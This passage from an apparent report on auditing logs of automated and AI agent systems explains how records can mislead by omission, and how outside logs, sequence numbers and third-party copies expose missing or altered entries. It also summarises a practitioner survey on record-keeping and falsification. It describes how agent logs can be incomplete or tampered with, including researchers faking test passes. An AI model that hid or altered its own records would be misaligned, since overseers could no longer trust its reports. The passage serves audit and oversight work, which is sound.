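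A record can also mislead by omission, even when every entry in it is true. SWE-agent, one of the five programs, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, replies were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model, yet the records looked complete.

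For omissions like these, Brandes relies on Zhao's proof that a log written only by the audited organisation can't show that nothing was left out, even if its hash chain is valid. Zhao assumes, in the organisation's favour, that it may omit actions but never invents them.

A single genuine action without approval is enough to disprove a claim that every action had approval, as long as the separate log of approvals is complete.

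### Counts, sequence numbers and outside witnesses

An outside count, such as the printing company's count of refusal letters, can show that something is missing from the record but not why. Zhao describes a signed agent log that passes verification and contains three emails, while the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

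Dai and colleagues compared the program's own record with an outside log entry by entry, because totals can match when one case is missing and another is duplicated. An entry found only in the outside log suggested that the program had omitted it, while one found only in the program's record suggested that it had been invented or changed. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

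A simpler check is to number cases in sequence and look for gaps. If the lender has records for cases 88103 and 88105 but not 88104, it knows to look for 88104. This works only if a separate system issues the number when the application arrives. If the program assigns numbers as it saves records, a decision it never saves won't leave a gap. A missing record at the end of the sequence won't leave one either, so the lender also has to compare the last recorded number with the last number issued. Many databases skip a number when an operation fails, so the lender should log these failures to distinguish harmless gaps from missing records.

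An outside party that keeps its own copy can confirm what a record contains. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the researchers' outside log exactly. A lender whose model provider retains no data wouldn't have this evidence, though applicants could still produce their decision letters.

A source can confirm only the information that reached it. In another experiment, the researchers changed failed software tests into passes before the results reached the model or the log of messages to it, so the log contained the same false results. A separate log of the test program's own status code exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. Similarly, the credit bureau could confirm the report it sent to the lender but not the income on the payslip.

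### What practitioners reported

Keeping records can also change how people work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. The researchers recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and screened them to find 100 who reported relevant experience. Respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

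In the survey, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, such as customer details, usage logs and performance measures. In answer to another question, 47% said they still kept some records by hand. The most common purpose for keeping records, chosen by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 31% mentioned legal compliance, while 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

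Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. Some mentioned better compliance, efficiency or employee wellbeing, and one said that employees had become more careful when recording orders and customer details. But 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

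There is less evidence of outright manipulation. Chappidi and colleagues warn that employees may alter the timing of records, put events in favourable categories or falsify entries. Brandes says some respondents described these practices, but the survey paper lists them as possibilities and doesn't count how often they happened. The one direct account it quotes describes people making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets, then reversing the changes after an audit.

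The positive answers deserve weight because most of the people who had seen a change gave them. They don't contradict the reports of evasion, since the same rule can make one employee more careful and lead another to hide mistakes. Both figures depend on what respondents noticed and chose to report. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common falsification is, but the account of temporary changes matters when planning a reconstruction test. If the lender announces which files it will review, staff could tidy them beforehand and restore them later. The lender should select files without warning and compare each one with the closing hash printed on the applicant's letter.
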